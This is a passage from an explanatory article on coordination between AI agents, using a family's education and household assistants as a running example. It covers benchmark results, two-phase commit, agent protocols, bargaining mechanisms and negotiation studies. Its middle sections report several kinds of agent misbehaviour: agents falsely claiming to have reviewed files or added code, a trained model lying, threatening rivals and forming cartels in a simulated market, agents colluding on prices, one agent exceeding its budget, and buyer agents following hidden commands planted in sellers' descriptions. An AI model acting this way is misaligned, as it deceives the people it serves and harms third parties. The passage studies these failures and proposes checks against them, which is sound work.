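In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead without guidance cut the score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Teams did best when the lead and all the agents were told the release manager's order of priority and the lead had to drop the last item at the start. They then averaged 97% over the three scenarios with both models, slightly more than the coordinator. When everybody knew the order but the lead did not have to drop anything, Opus 5 scored only 45% in the hardest scenario. A lead may not be necessary,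 because Opus 5's agents did about as well as the best teams with a lead when they were told only the order, and Sonnet 5's did when they were also told to drop the last item. Each version ran about five times per scenario, so small differences mean little.

Maya's assistants could use the same rule when a weekend is too full. If they have planned three study sessions and a family visit, they should decide on Friday which session to drop, so that they don't leave all three unfinished.

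In the clinic, three instructions raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Agents had to look for a routine appointment they could move before offering anything other than a same-day visit, act on facts about a patient even if another caller supplied them, and book the visit before ending the call. The coordinator's rates were lower, at 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5, but it never received the instructions and might have improved as well.

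Instructions helped less with group orders. House rules told the agents not to place an order until everyone had something in it, and not to change another person's items without asking. With these rules, the share of runs that met the request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5's teams and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5's, still well below the coordinator's rate. In more than 90% of cases where an agent's edit to someone else's items went against the request, the agent still made the edit before that person's agent had sent any message.

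The researchers then had the ordering software enforce some rules. They took team runs that had failed and repeated them, with these results:

| Rule that the software enforced | Opus 5, failed runs recovered | Sonnet 5, failed runs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only the lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
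| Same block, plus notes on items and sign-off by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many failed runs succeeded the second time by luck, so each change should be compared with a plain rerun. Compared with that, blocking orders while messages are unread raised the success rate by 28 percentage points with Opus 5 and 32 with Sonnet 5. Putting one agent in charge of the order did not raise it, presumably because that agent could also leave messages unread.

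The study has several limits. Language models helped to write the scenarios, and Claude models judged whether an agent had consented or fabricated a claim, but the study didn't check their judgements against those of humans. A program scored the outcomes, so the main results don't rely on those judgements. However, the way each simulation delivered messages and scheduled the agents did affect the results, and outcomes varied a lot from run to run. Others can test the findings on MAMUBench, a benchmark of the 74 scenarios outside the merge queue, but a single pass with teams of Opus 5 agents that talk to each other uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

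A home differs from these settings too. The smallest groups in the study had four users, whereas Maya's two assistants serve the same family. She probably needn't worry about most of the agents leaving the work to a few, but one assistant could still book the dentist while the other's message is waiting. The remedies also assume that somebody controls the shared system. Paliskara and colleagues say this is not always so, but in a home the parents usually do, because they choose the calendar and the router.

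### Promises that nobody can check

An assistant may read every message and still not do what it promised. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CooperBench* with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible but involve overlapping code, so the agents have to coordinate. They can message each other at any time, but each works on its own copy and can't see the other's. At the end, a program merges the two versions and tests both features.

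Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 that split two features between them succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both. The pairs spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on where each would work and still build parts that didn't fit together. One pair divided up the lines of code correctly but never discussed the values their code should use. Maya's assistants could similarly agree on Saturday at ten without settling whether she will be at home with a charged tablet.

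Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if that work would not happen. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reproduces another exchange in which one agent warns that adding a certain section will cause a conflict, and the other replies that it will add the complete section.

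An underlying reason may be that developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify. This is sensible when a user might be lying, but an agent that can't see its partner's copy has only the partner's word to rely on. Khatua and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

The successful pairs made promises specific enough to check. They named exact files and lines, and both agents confirmed who would do what. When the first message contained a plan, the two versions conflicted in 29% of runs, compared with 51% when it didn't. For Maya, "By 20:30 tonight the calendar will show revision on Saturday from 10:00 to 10:45, with Maya at home" is a much better promise than "I'll keep Saturday free", because a program can check the calendar entry at 20:31.

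### What newer models have changed

Later results on the same benchmark are better. The project's website (CooperBench, 2026) reports a rerun in May with GPT-5.5. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that turns a team's repeated mistakes into rules that software enforces. The table compares a single agent, two agents without a leader, and a more organised team.

| Test | One agent | Two agents | Organised team |
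|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | not tested |
| May rerun, GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| Du and colleagues, 47 tasks with one model | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The gap between one agent and two nearly disappeared in the rerun, but the stronger model may not be the only reason. The agents in the rerun could also fetch each other's code, which the original pairs could not. This led to a new mistake in 32% of the tasks, where both agents copied so much from each other that they ended up with identical versions missing one of the features.

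The organised team had a lead, a shared task list and a shared notes folder. In a smaller test with about 50 tasks, the success rate fell from 62% to 42% without the task list and to 33% without the folder. As in the clinic, the agents benefited from all being able to see the state of the work in one place. The lead spent about two minutes longer than the other agent on combining the two features, and most of the remaining failures came from combined versions that didn't run.

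Du and colleagues also tested whether enforcing rules helps. They gave new agents the rules that an earlier team had developed. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% when they had the rules as text and 41.2% when software also enforced them. This experiment and the one on group orders suggest that a calendar that rejects bad changes would work better than a note asking the assistants not to make them.

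Results from other benchmarks are mixed. In *TeamBench* (2026), working in a team raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 20 points but that of the stronger Opus 4.7 by only 2. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for simulated robots, a single central planner succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 40% for separate agents that communicated and 37% for those that did not. The strongest models in that benchmark performed well in larger teams. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that the most capable coding agents outperformed specialised methods at coordinating with unfamiliar partners in two cooperative games, but not in the card game Hanabi.

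In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash on 48 difficult business and software tasks whose parts depend on each other. No arrangement of agents completed more than three tasks. But a single agent did no better than agents working together, so these results reflect the tasks' difficulty more than poor cooperation.

The agents in all of these tests share a goal. Paliskara and colleagues studied models more recent than GPT-5.5, and teams of these models still did far worse than a coordinator when each agent had its own user. Models seem to have improved more at teamwork than at keeping agreements between people with different interests.

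### Option B, step by step

Databases have long used a method called two-phase commit to make several changes together or not at all. A bank transfer, for instance, has to take money from one account and add it to another, and doing only half would be worse than doing nothing. In the first phase, a central program checks whether each participant can carry out its part. In the second, it instructs them all either to go ahead or to stop.

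The family's calendar service could run this program. It needs no judgement, so ordinary code is enough. For option B it would work as follows:

1. **Permissions.** Each assistant can change only what it looks after. The education assistant can edit study sessions, and the household assistant can edit film night and the router. Neither can delete the other's entries.
2. **Reservation.** At 20:10 the education assistant puts a hold on Saturday from 10:00 to 10:45. Nobody else can take the time while the hold lasts, and the hold lapses by itself if the assistants never finish.
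3. **First phase.** The program sends both assistants the full text of the agreement and asks whether they can do their part. The education assistant checks that it has a 45-minute paper, and the household assistant checks that film night can move. An assistant that answers yes must keep its part possible until it hears the decision. The program doesn't accept a yes from an assistant with unread messages, and it also needs Maya's consent to Saturday.
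4. **Second phase.** If every answer is yes by 20:30 and the plan respects the hard limits, the program makes all three changes. If anyone says no or doesn't reply, it releases the hold and changes nothing.
5. **Log.** For each change, the program records the old value, the new value, the time, the assistant responsible and the agreement it belongs to.
6. **Undo.** The log lets the program reverse the changes, starting with the last, if something turns out to be wrong.

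Several recent designs for AI agents follow this pattern. *Cordon* (2026) has an agent prepare a whole task, checks it as a unit, and holds back any effect on the outside world until the check succeeds. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) emphasises that a successful check has to stay true until the agent acts on it. Saturday may be free when the education assistant looks at 20:10 but taken at 20:12. The hold in step 2 deals with this problem. Similarly, one of the instructions that Paliskara and colleagues tested in the clinic required agents to cancel the old appointment and book the new one as a single action, because somebody else could take the slot in between.

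In two-phase commit, an assistant that has said yes must wait for the decision, so if the calendar service crashes during the wait, the evening stays on hold. Letting the hold expire solves this, but then the household assistant might receive the go-ahead and move film night while the education assistant misses the message and loses its Saturday slot. The program can avoid this by writing its decision in the log before it tells anyone, so that an assistant that missed the message can look it up. The hold should also last well beyond the 20:30 deadline. Each agreement also needs a number, so that a repeated message doesn't give Maya two sessions on Saturday.

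Waiting can take a long time when agents work slowly. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes letting them carry on instead, notifying them when something they relied on has changed, and leaving them to repair their plans. If the dentist can see Maya only at ten on Saturday, the education assistant would get a notice and could propose half past eleven, but it would need her consent to the new time. Her consent to ten o'clock should lapse if the session moves, just as an agent's sign-off lapsed in the strictest version of the group-order software whenever somebody changed the item it covered.

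Some steps cannot be fully undone. The household assistant can move film night back to Friday, but if it has already invited the grandparents, it can only send an apology. It cannot give Maya back an evening she has spent revising. The assistants should therefore leave irreversible steps until last. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) adopts the rule that an agent may make a change only if it has an action that compensates for it. Under this rule, the assistants should ask a parent before taking any step they couldn't compensate for.

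### A promise that has to last until Saturday

The commit procedure guarantees that Saturday's session is in the calendar tonight, but not that it will take place. Under option B, the household assistant benefits first, since dinner is undisturbed and Maya is offline at 21:30. If an aunt then invites the family to brunch on Saturday, the household assistant's objective gives it a reason to cancel the revision session, and by then the education assistant has nothing left to withhold in response.

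The education assistant can foresee this, and its doubts affect the bargaining. Suppose it scores option B at 7 if Saturday's session goes ahead and 3 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the household assistant keeps the morning free, B is worth

7*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 4*p*.

With the other scores unchanged, Nash's rule picks B only if the education assistant scores it above 4, so *p* must be more than one quarter. At a lower probability, the family would get option C, with its early dinner, even though they would have reached a fairer deal if everyone had believed the promise.

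A commitment device is an advance arrangement that makes a promise harder or less worthwhile to break. The calendar could prevent Saturday's session from being moved unless both assistants agree. Or the agreement could automatically give the education assistant Sunday at ten if Saturday's session falls through. This second option leaves more room for an aunt's invitation, and it removes most of the household assistant's reason to cancel for convenience.

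The device should bind the assistants but not the people they serve, so a parent must be able to override the lock. It should also expire. A rule that protects Saturday mornings is reasonable until Monday's exam, but in July it would needlessly keep the family from going on holiday. The lock can't make Maya turn up, but the tablet can record whether she started the session, so both assistants can check whether the agreement worked before they rely on Saturdays again.

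### What the agent-to-agent standards supply

If different companies made the two assistants, they need a common standard for exchanging these messages, such as Agent2Agent (A2A). Under A2A, each assistant publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the first stable version appeared in March 2026 and added signed cards, which make it harder for an impostor to pose as the family's education assistant.

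In A2A, one agent can send another a task, check its status, follow its progress or cancel it. A task is in one of nine states, such as submitted, working, completed or rejected. One state means that the agent needs more input. VIPS's *Creativity · Agent Protocol*, a teaching page, explains that the agent then pauses, asks its question and resumes when it has an answer. A task can run for hours, and the first agent can disconnect and check back later. The household assistant could therefore ask the education assistant to shorten tonight's session, then wait while the education assistant consults Maya.

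A second standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an assistant to tools and data, such as the calendar. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), MCP determines what an agent can know, and A2A determines what it can discuss with other agents. Neither determines what the agent is allowed to do, so the AAM/5C model adds its own rule for permissions.

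Much of what option B needs is missing. A2A can carry an offer or a promise as text, but its specification doesn't define how agents negotiate, resolve conflicts or reach consensus. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes A2A as a standard for delegation, which helps an agent find another one to do a job. Developers can write extensions, but none of the four official examples deals with governance. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol had specific messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering an offer. It merged into A2A in August 2025, but Maya's assistants would still need to agree among themselves on what counts as acceptance.

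The standard states can also be misleading. An A2A agent doesn't show others how it works, so "completed" means only that the agent says it has finished, like the tick beside the missing code in CooperBench. Cancelling a task asks the other agent to stop but doesn't undo what it has already changed. When the household assistant sees "completed", it should check the calendar and move film night only once Saturday's session is there.

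## Misreporting, unequal skill and collusion

Adding the scores and multiplying the gains both assume that the assistants report their scores accurately. The household assistant can check the calendar for Saturday's session, but it has no similar way to check that option B is worth a 7 to the education assistant, because each assistant is the only source of its own scores.

### Why an assistant would misstate its case

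Both assistants serve Maya's family, so neither has an obvious reason to mislead the other, but the company that makes one of them might have a reason. A tutoring company that charges by the session earns more when Maya studies more, and it could tell its assistant to rate long sessions generously. This motive is plausible, but the example isn't a documented case.

Training can produce the same result without anybody intending it. A developer who rewards an assistant for the study time it secures also rewards exaggerations that secure more of it. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic blamed that training, together with training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out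 for Opus 4.8. Anderson expects a related problem if developers reward each agent for its share of a team's work, since an agent could then gain by claiming credit for work it hadn't done.

Assistants also misreport when they have no rival. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. In two thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some of the files. In about four fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with that false claim missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. The education assistant could likewise report that it had reviewed Maya's last ten practice papers after opening only six.

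The household assistant can't tell from a message whether a false claim comes from a sales target, a training reward or carelessness. A false claim affects the deal in the same way whatever its cause, so a check that works only against deliberate lies would miss many of them.

### Two false reports

Suppose the parents have told the assistants to add their scores and choose the option with the highest total, and the education assistant triples all of its own scores.

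| Option | Honest total | Total with education scores tripled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 32 |
| B | 14 | 28 |
| C | 13 | 29 |
| D | 11 | 13 |

Option A now wins, although the household assistant prefers the fallback to it. The education assistant didn't need to triple its scores, because multiplying them by anything over five thirds puts A ahead of B. If 21:30 is a hard limit, A is unavailable and C wins with the tripled scores.

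Option B still has the highest Nash product. Tripling the education assistant's reported gains over the fallback raises them from 5 to 15 for B and from 6 to 18 for C, so the products are 15 × 3 = 45 and 18 × 1 = 18. Option A is still excluded because it would leave the household assistant worse off than the fallback, whatever the education assistant reports.

Requiring everyone to use a scale from 0 to 10 would prevent tripling, but not a lie about a single option. If the education assistant reports B as a 3, the totals are 12, 10, 13 and 11, and C wins. The same lie also succeeds under the Nash product, as the earlier calculations with scores showed.

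Misreporting the value of the fallback is an even easier way to change the result. If the education assistant claims that the fallback is worth 7 to it instead of 2, its reported gain is 0 from B and 1 from C. The Nash products are then 0 × 3 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the rule picks C and the education assistant gets a true score of 8 instead of 7. The formula can't detect the false claim, but Maya's father probably would, because it implies that losing a half-finished practice paper at 21:30 is as good as 90 minutes of revision spread over two days.

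The household assistant can respond by falsely claiming a fallback of 6, which makes C look worse for it than no deal. If the education assistant then raises its own claim to 7.5, it rejects B while the household assistant rejects C. They end up with the fallback, which by their true scores is worse for both than either deal.

### What it takes to make honesty pay

Economists have studied whether better rules could make honest reports worthwhile. They use the term "mechanism" for a set of rules that turns reports into an outcome, and perhaps into payments.

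Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some bargaining problems have no perfect mechanism. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one item. Each side knows only what the item is worth to itself. The two values are independent, and they come from continuous ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale makes sense. No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

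- Honest reporting is the best strategy for each side if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Whatever the buyer pays, the seller receives, with no outside money.
- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

Suppose a second-hand tablet is equally likely to be worth anything from £0 to £100 to each side. The best mechanism that meets the first three conditions allows a sale only if the buyer values the tablet at least £25 more than the seller does. Some worthwhile sales therefore never happen, and the two sides lose about 16% of the possible gains from trade. A cleverer mediator couldn't avoid this loss, because the theorem covers every possible procedure.

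The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, achieves honesty and efficiency by giving up the balanced budget. Everyone reports a value for every option, and a program chooses the option with the highest total. Each party then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the others do, provided that:

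- each party can put its scores in money, and a pound matters equally to it whatever the outcome
- each party's scores depend only on what it knows itself
- the parties don't collude.

Suppose each point in Maya's table is worth £1. The education assistant then does best by reporting honestly. If both assistants are honest, B is chosen. B is worth £7 to the household assistant, which would have had D, worth £10, without the education assistant. The education assistant pays the £3 difference and keeps £4 of the £7 that B is worth to it. If it triples its scores, it gets A, which is worth £10 to it, but it pays 10 − 2 = £8 and keeps only £2. If it exaggerates just enough to get C, it pays 10 − 5 = £5 and keeps £3.

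The household assistant also pays £3. The £6 has to go outside the family, because returning it according to the reports could make lying worthwhile again. The household assistant is left with 7 − 3 = 4, which is no better than the fallback, so the payment that keeps reports honest has cancelled its whole gain from the deal. The assistants could avoid the payments by colluding. If both claimed that B was worth 20, B would still win, neither would appear to have made the other worse off, and neither would pay.

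A home can't use this mechanism as it stands. The assistants have no money of their own, and charging the family budget for the education assistant's exaggerations would punish the family. Without payments, the available rules are much worse. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a rule chooses among three or more options without using chance, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting a preference, then the same party always gets its way.

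The parents do have powers that these theorems leave out. They can order both assistants to accept a result and can inspect how each one arrived at its scores, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders can refuse to take part and can keep their values secret.

They can also limit how often each assistant makes a strong claim, for example by letting it call only three evenings a month urgent. If the education assistant calls an ordinary Thursday urgent, it has one fewer claim for the week before an exam. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that such limits make nearly honest reporting worthwhile when the same parties face many similar, unrelated decisions. School exams come in clusters, so the decisions are related and a family could expect only part of that benefit.

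### When one model bargains better

Even if both assistants are honest, one may be the better negotiator. In December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five AI models. The announcement, summarised in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), named neither the models nor the winner. The study is almost certainly *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which reports a tournament of exactly that size and has five authors, four of whom work at Yale.

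In each negotiation, one model sold an item and another tried to buy it. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. If the minimum is £40 and the maximum is £100, they have £60 to divide, and a price of £70 gives each of them half. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. In 400 of these, some price would have suited both sides. The table shows the average share each model won in the deals it reached on those 400 listings.

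| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 made the most of it. It opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and lowered its price fast enough to close deals. It completed 98% of its possible deals as a buyer and 96% as a seller, the highest rate in each role, so its tough bargaining didn't lead to fewer deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. In each round it raised its offer about two thirds of the way to its maximum, yet it completed only 86% of its possible deals, the lowest rate of any buyer. When it bought from o3, it kept less than 12% of the available gain.

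A strong negotiator could also persuade a weak one to accept a loss. In the 200 listings where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold to o3 below their own minimum price 11.5% and 9.5% of the time, respectively. Even the best pairs missed some worthwhile deals. Bergemann and colleagues relate this to Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

All five models date from 2025, but newer models also differ in bargaining skill. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models bargain with simulated suppliers and scored them on a scale where accepting the supplier's opening quote earns 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style.

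Warmth may help as well as toughness. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents instructed by contestants, and MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents did better. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Yale result, because an agent can be friendly in tone and still concede slowly. The contest also covered several kinds of scenario, whereas the Yale tournament was only about price.

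### Losing without noticing

People may not realise that their agent is the weaker one. Anthropic secretly ran extra versions of its office market in which each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. An Opus agent sold the folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Across items that sold more than once, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12.

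The employees rated the deals as about equally fair whichever model had represented them. The ratings were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 meant perfectly balanced. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

Some failures had causes other than weak bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books after a five-minute chat with each owner. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model again mattered more than the instructions, but the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that knew its budget but didn't follow it. It was told to spend $500 on an iPhone and bought one for $900. According to the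 same article, a weaker buying agent usually costs its user around 2% of the price, far less than that $400 overspend.

An agent can also gain an advantage just by being quick. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets where customers' agents bought meals and building work from businesses' agents. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Customers' agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which made speed worth 10 to 30 times as much as quality.

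In tests by Bansal and colleagues, some businesses made false claims, such as invented awards, fake reviews and warnings of food poisoning at a rival. Others hid commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and the hidden commands often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. The researchers wrote the false claims themselves, so the results don't show how many sellers would try this.

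### From the market to the kitchen table

In a market, a dollar that the buyer's agent loses goes to the seller. Maya's assistants have the same principals, so when one out-argues the other, nobody in the family gains. The family gets a worse decision, with more study or more sleep than it would have chosen, depending on which company paid for the stronger model. The price gaps from these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be at home.

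Much of a strong negotiator's advantage also comes from keeping secrets and making opening demands. If both assistants show their scores and a program calculates the Nash product, the education assistant gains nothing by opening with a demand for three hours. The parents can remove the bias towards early proposals by having the program collect a proposal from each assistant before showing any. Skill still matters when the assistants argue over what a score should be or propose options that nobody has listed.

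The market results apply much more directly when the assistants have different principals. This happens when the school supplies the education assistant, when Maya's separated parents each have their own, or when the household assistant haggles with a tutoring agency. Each side then has reason to keep its limit secret, and a weaker agent can get its user a worse deal.

### When assistants agree too easily

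A lack of conflict between assistants can also be a problem. In another experiment from its August 2026 report, Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game. Each bought the same product wholesale for 10 and resold it, trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to 10. Given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

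The agents kept colluding after their communication channel was removed, by watching a public board of listings and matching each other's prices to the penny. No agent had to propose fixing prices, because each could see what the others charged and had a reason not to undercut them.

Maya's assistants don't sell anything, but they could make a similar arrangement at her expense, because neither scores her free time. The education assistant could support a Sunday of chores in exchange for the household assistant's support for a Saturday of revision. Both scores would go up, and Maya would lose her weekend. This looks just like the useful trades across several issues that bargaining makes possible, except that the loss falls on somebody whose interest neither assistant counts. The parents should therefore ask who gives something up in a deal, especially one the assistants reached quickly.

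Assistants that run on the same model may also agree because they make the same mistakes. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their working copy of the code. If two such assistants both tell Maya's mother that a plan is safe, she has little more reason to believe it than if only one had said so.

### Trusting too much and too little

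Two more of Anthropic's experiments tested how well agents judge what others tell them. In one, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only partly overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. An attentive agent could still find the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

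As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better in the other scenarios too.

In the other experiment, no agent lied. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that, put together, favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Over 400 trials per model, Mythos 5's groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

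Telling assistants to be more suspicious would help in the scout experiment, where agents believed a source they should have doubted. But it would do harm in the group experiment, where agents held back what only they knew or gave it too little weight against the apparent consensus. A listener can have trouble telling a lie from a crucial piece of private knowledge, because each is a claim from one source that contradicts what everyone else believes.

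Suppose that over a school term the education assistant makes ten claims that only it can support, and three are false. The household assistant will act on three false claims if it believes them all, and ignore seven true ones if it believes none. Being moderately suspicious of all ten only exchanges some errors of one kind for errors of the other. To reduce both, the household assistant needs a way to tell the true claims from the false ones, such as calling Maya's father.

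The scouts' overlapping reports provided that kind of check, but the groups' private facts didn't. A family can create overlap on purpose by having both the tablet and the household assistant record when Maya starts a Saturday session. A false attendance figure will then contradict at least one of the records.

### Which remedies would help

Anthropic points out that people vary their level of trust. Courts treat testimony from an interested party with caution but still protect a lone witness, and a reputation gives people something to lose by lying. It notes that agents have no equivalent of either yet. A home could adopt simple versions of several such institutions, though each covers only part of the problem.

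The best first step is to base scores on facts that can be checked. The parents could have an ordinary program calculate the education assistant's scores from minutes of study, attendance and days until the exam, using a formula they have approved. To get a higher score, the assistant would then have to falsify a record that the tablet also keeps. But no record shows how much a calm dinner is worth, so people still have to choose the formula.

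An open log of claims, scores and agreements lets the parents find errors later and makes an arrangement at Maya's expense easier to notice. But a log that competing agents can read can also help them collude, as the public board did for the pricing agents. A family that asks three tutoring agencies for quotes should therefore keep each quote hidden from the other two.

Reading the log takes time, so a parent may want a neutral mediator to do it. A mediator can hear from each assistant in confidence, as the model that improved the web-domain deals did, but it can't make them tell the truth. It would also be a poor judge if it shared their blind spots. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family, which would be sensible for mediators too.

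Reputation works better in a home than in a market of strangers, because the same assistants meet every week. If the education assistant keeps predicting that Maya will miss her Saturday sessions and she keeps attending, the household assistant should give less weight to the education assistant's next prediction. The parents could track these predictions automatically. They would have to restart the record whenever the company replaced the underlying model, and they couldn't use it to catch an assistant that only exaggerates how much it values something.

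Few parents could find a sales target hidden in an assistant's instructions, so an outside auditor, such as a consumer group or the school, needs to check for one. The auditor could compare the assistant's claims with its activity records, as NolanSmyth and colleagues did, or give it the same evening twice with the options in a different order and see whether its scores change. Anderson warns against assuming that using one model to grade another's honesty during training will solve the problem. If lying still earns a high reward, the model being trained can learn to lie more subtly. An audit is therefore more useful if the developer responds by changing what training rewards than if it just trains the assistant until it passes.

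### Can't they just pool what they know?

One objection is that most of these mechanisms are meant for strangers. Two assistants that work for the same family have nothing to hide from each other, so they could share everything and look for the best plan together.

The objection is largely right about secrecy in the case of Maya's assistants. Once they share their records and the reasons for their scores, the household assistant no longer has to guess what the education assistant would accept, and many false claims become easy to catch. The parents should insist on this sharing wherever they can.

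But the groups of four in Anthropic's experiment had a common task, permission to share information and no reason to deceive each other, and most still failed to combine what they knew. The single agent's near-perfect results suggest a better procedure, in which each assistant writes down every relevant fact before anyone proposes a plan, and one agent or person then decides using the full list. The list should be selective, because extra material can distract a model. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the value that Claude Sonnet 4 obtained for its customers fell by 65%.

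Maya may also have told the education assistant something in confidence, such as that she can't sleep because she is afraid of failing. If it passes this on, her parents may read it in the log, and she may stop confiding in it. It could instead tell the household assistant only that it has a reason to prefer an earlier session tonight, and ask Maya whether it may say more. The household assistant would then have to trust a claim it can't check, but the family may well accept that drawback.

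## Explaining the outcome to the people affected

Maya and her father both need enough information to accept the plan or argue against it. When Maya hears that she has to revise on Saturday morning, "the assistants agreed" won't satisfy her, because she was at school while they bargained and neither assistant's score included her free time. Her father was looking forward to Friday's film and will have different questions.

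Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, point out that decisions balancing several people's preferences are harder to explain than most AI decisions. Everybody agrees that a program labelling a photograph should get the label right, but a person affected by one of these decisions may know only their own preferences and be unable to tell what the system was aiming for. In their example, Bob shares a taxi with Alice and is annoyed that it drops her off first. The system could tell him that her stop adds only five minutes to his trip, that dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers, or that sharing saves him $10. It could also tell him that she teaches at eight and would otherwise be late, but Alice may not want a stranger to know that.

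### What an explanation should contain

An explanation of a negotiated result should have five parts:

| Part | In Maya's case |
|---|---|
| Options considered | 90 minutes tonight (A), 45 tonight and 45 on Saturday (B), 60 tonight after an early dinner (C), no study tonight (D) |
| What decided the matter | Only B and C beat the fallback for both assistants, and B had the higher product of gains (15 against 6) |
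| What each side gave up | Education assistant: finishing the revision tonight. Household assistant: a free Saturday morning and Friday's film night. Maya: her Saturday morning |
| What would have changed the result | C would have won if an early dinner bothered nobody, if the Saturday session had less than a one in four chance of taking place, or if Maya had refused to work on Saturday |
| How to contest it | Whom to tell, by when, and what happens next |

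The list of options lets people spot one the assistants missed, such as revising before dinner. The conditions that would have changed the result are often the easiest part to check. Maya's father, for example, knows whether he minds eating early and doesn't need to understand the Nash product to say so.

The assistants should send the explanation in the afternoon, while an early dinner is still possible, because a right to contest the plan is of little use once the alternatives are gone.

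### Why B and not A?

People who are unhappy with a decision usually ask why they didn't get something else. A contrastive explanation compares the result with the alternative they had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing such explanations automatically. One of its examples is a shared storage room too small for everybody's furniture.

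1. Alice asks why her bed isn't in the store. The program adds a requirement that it must be.
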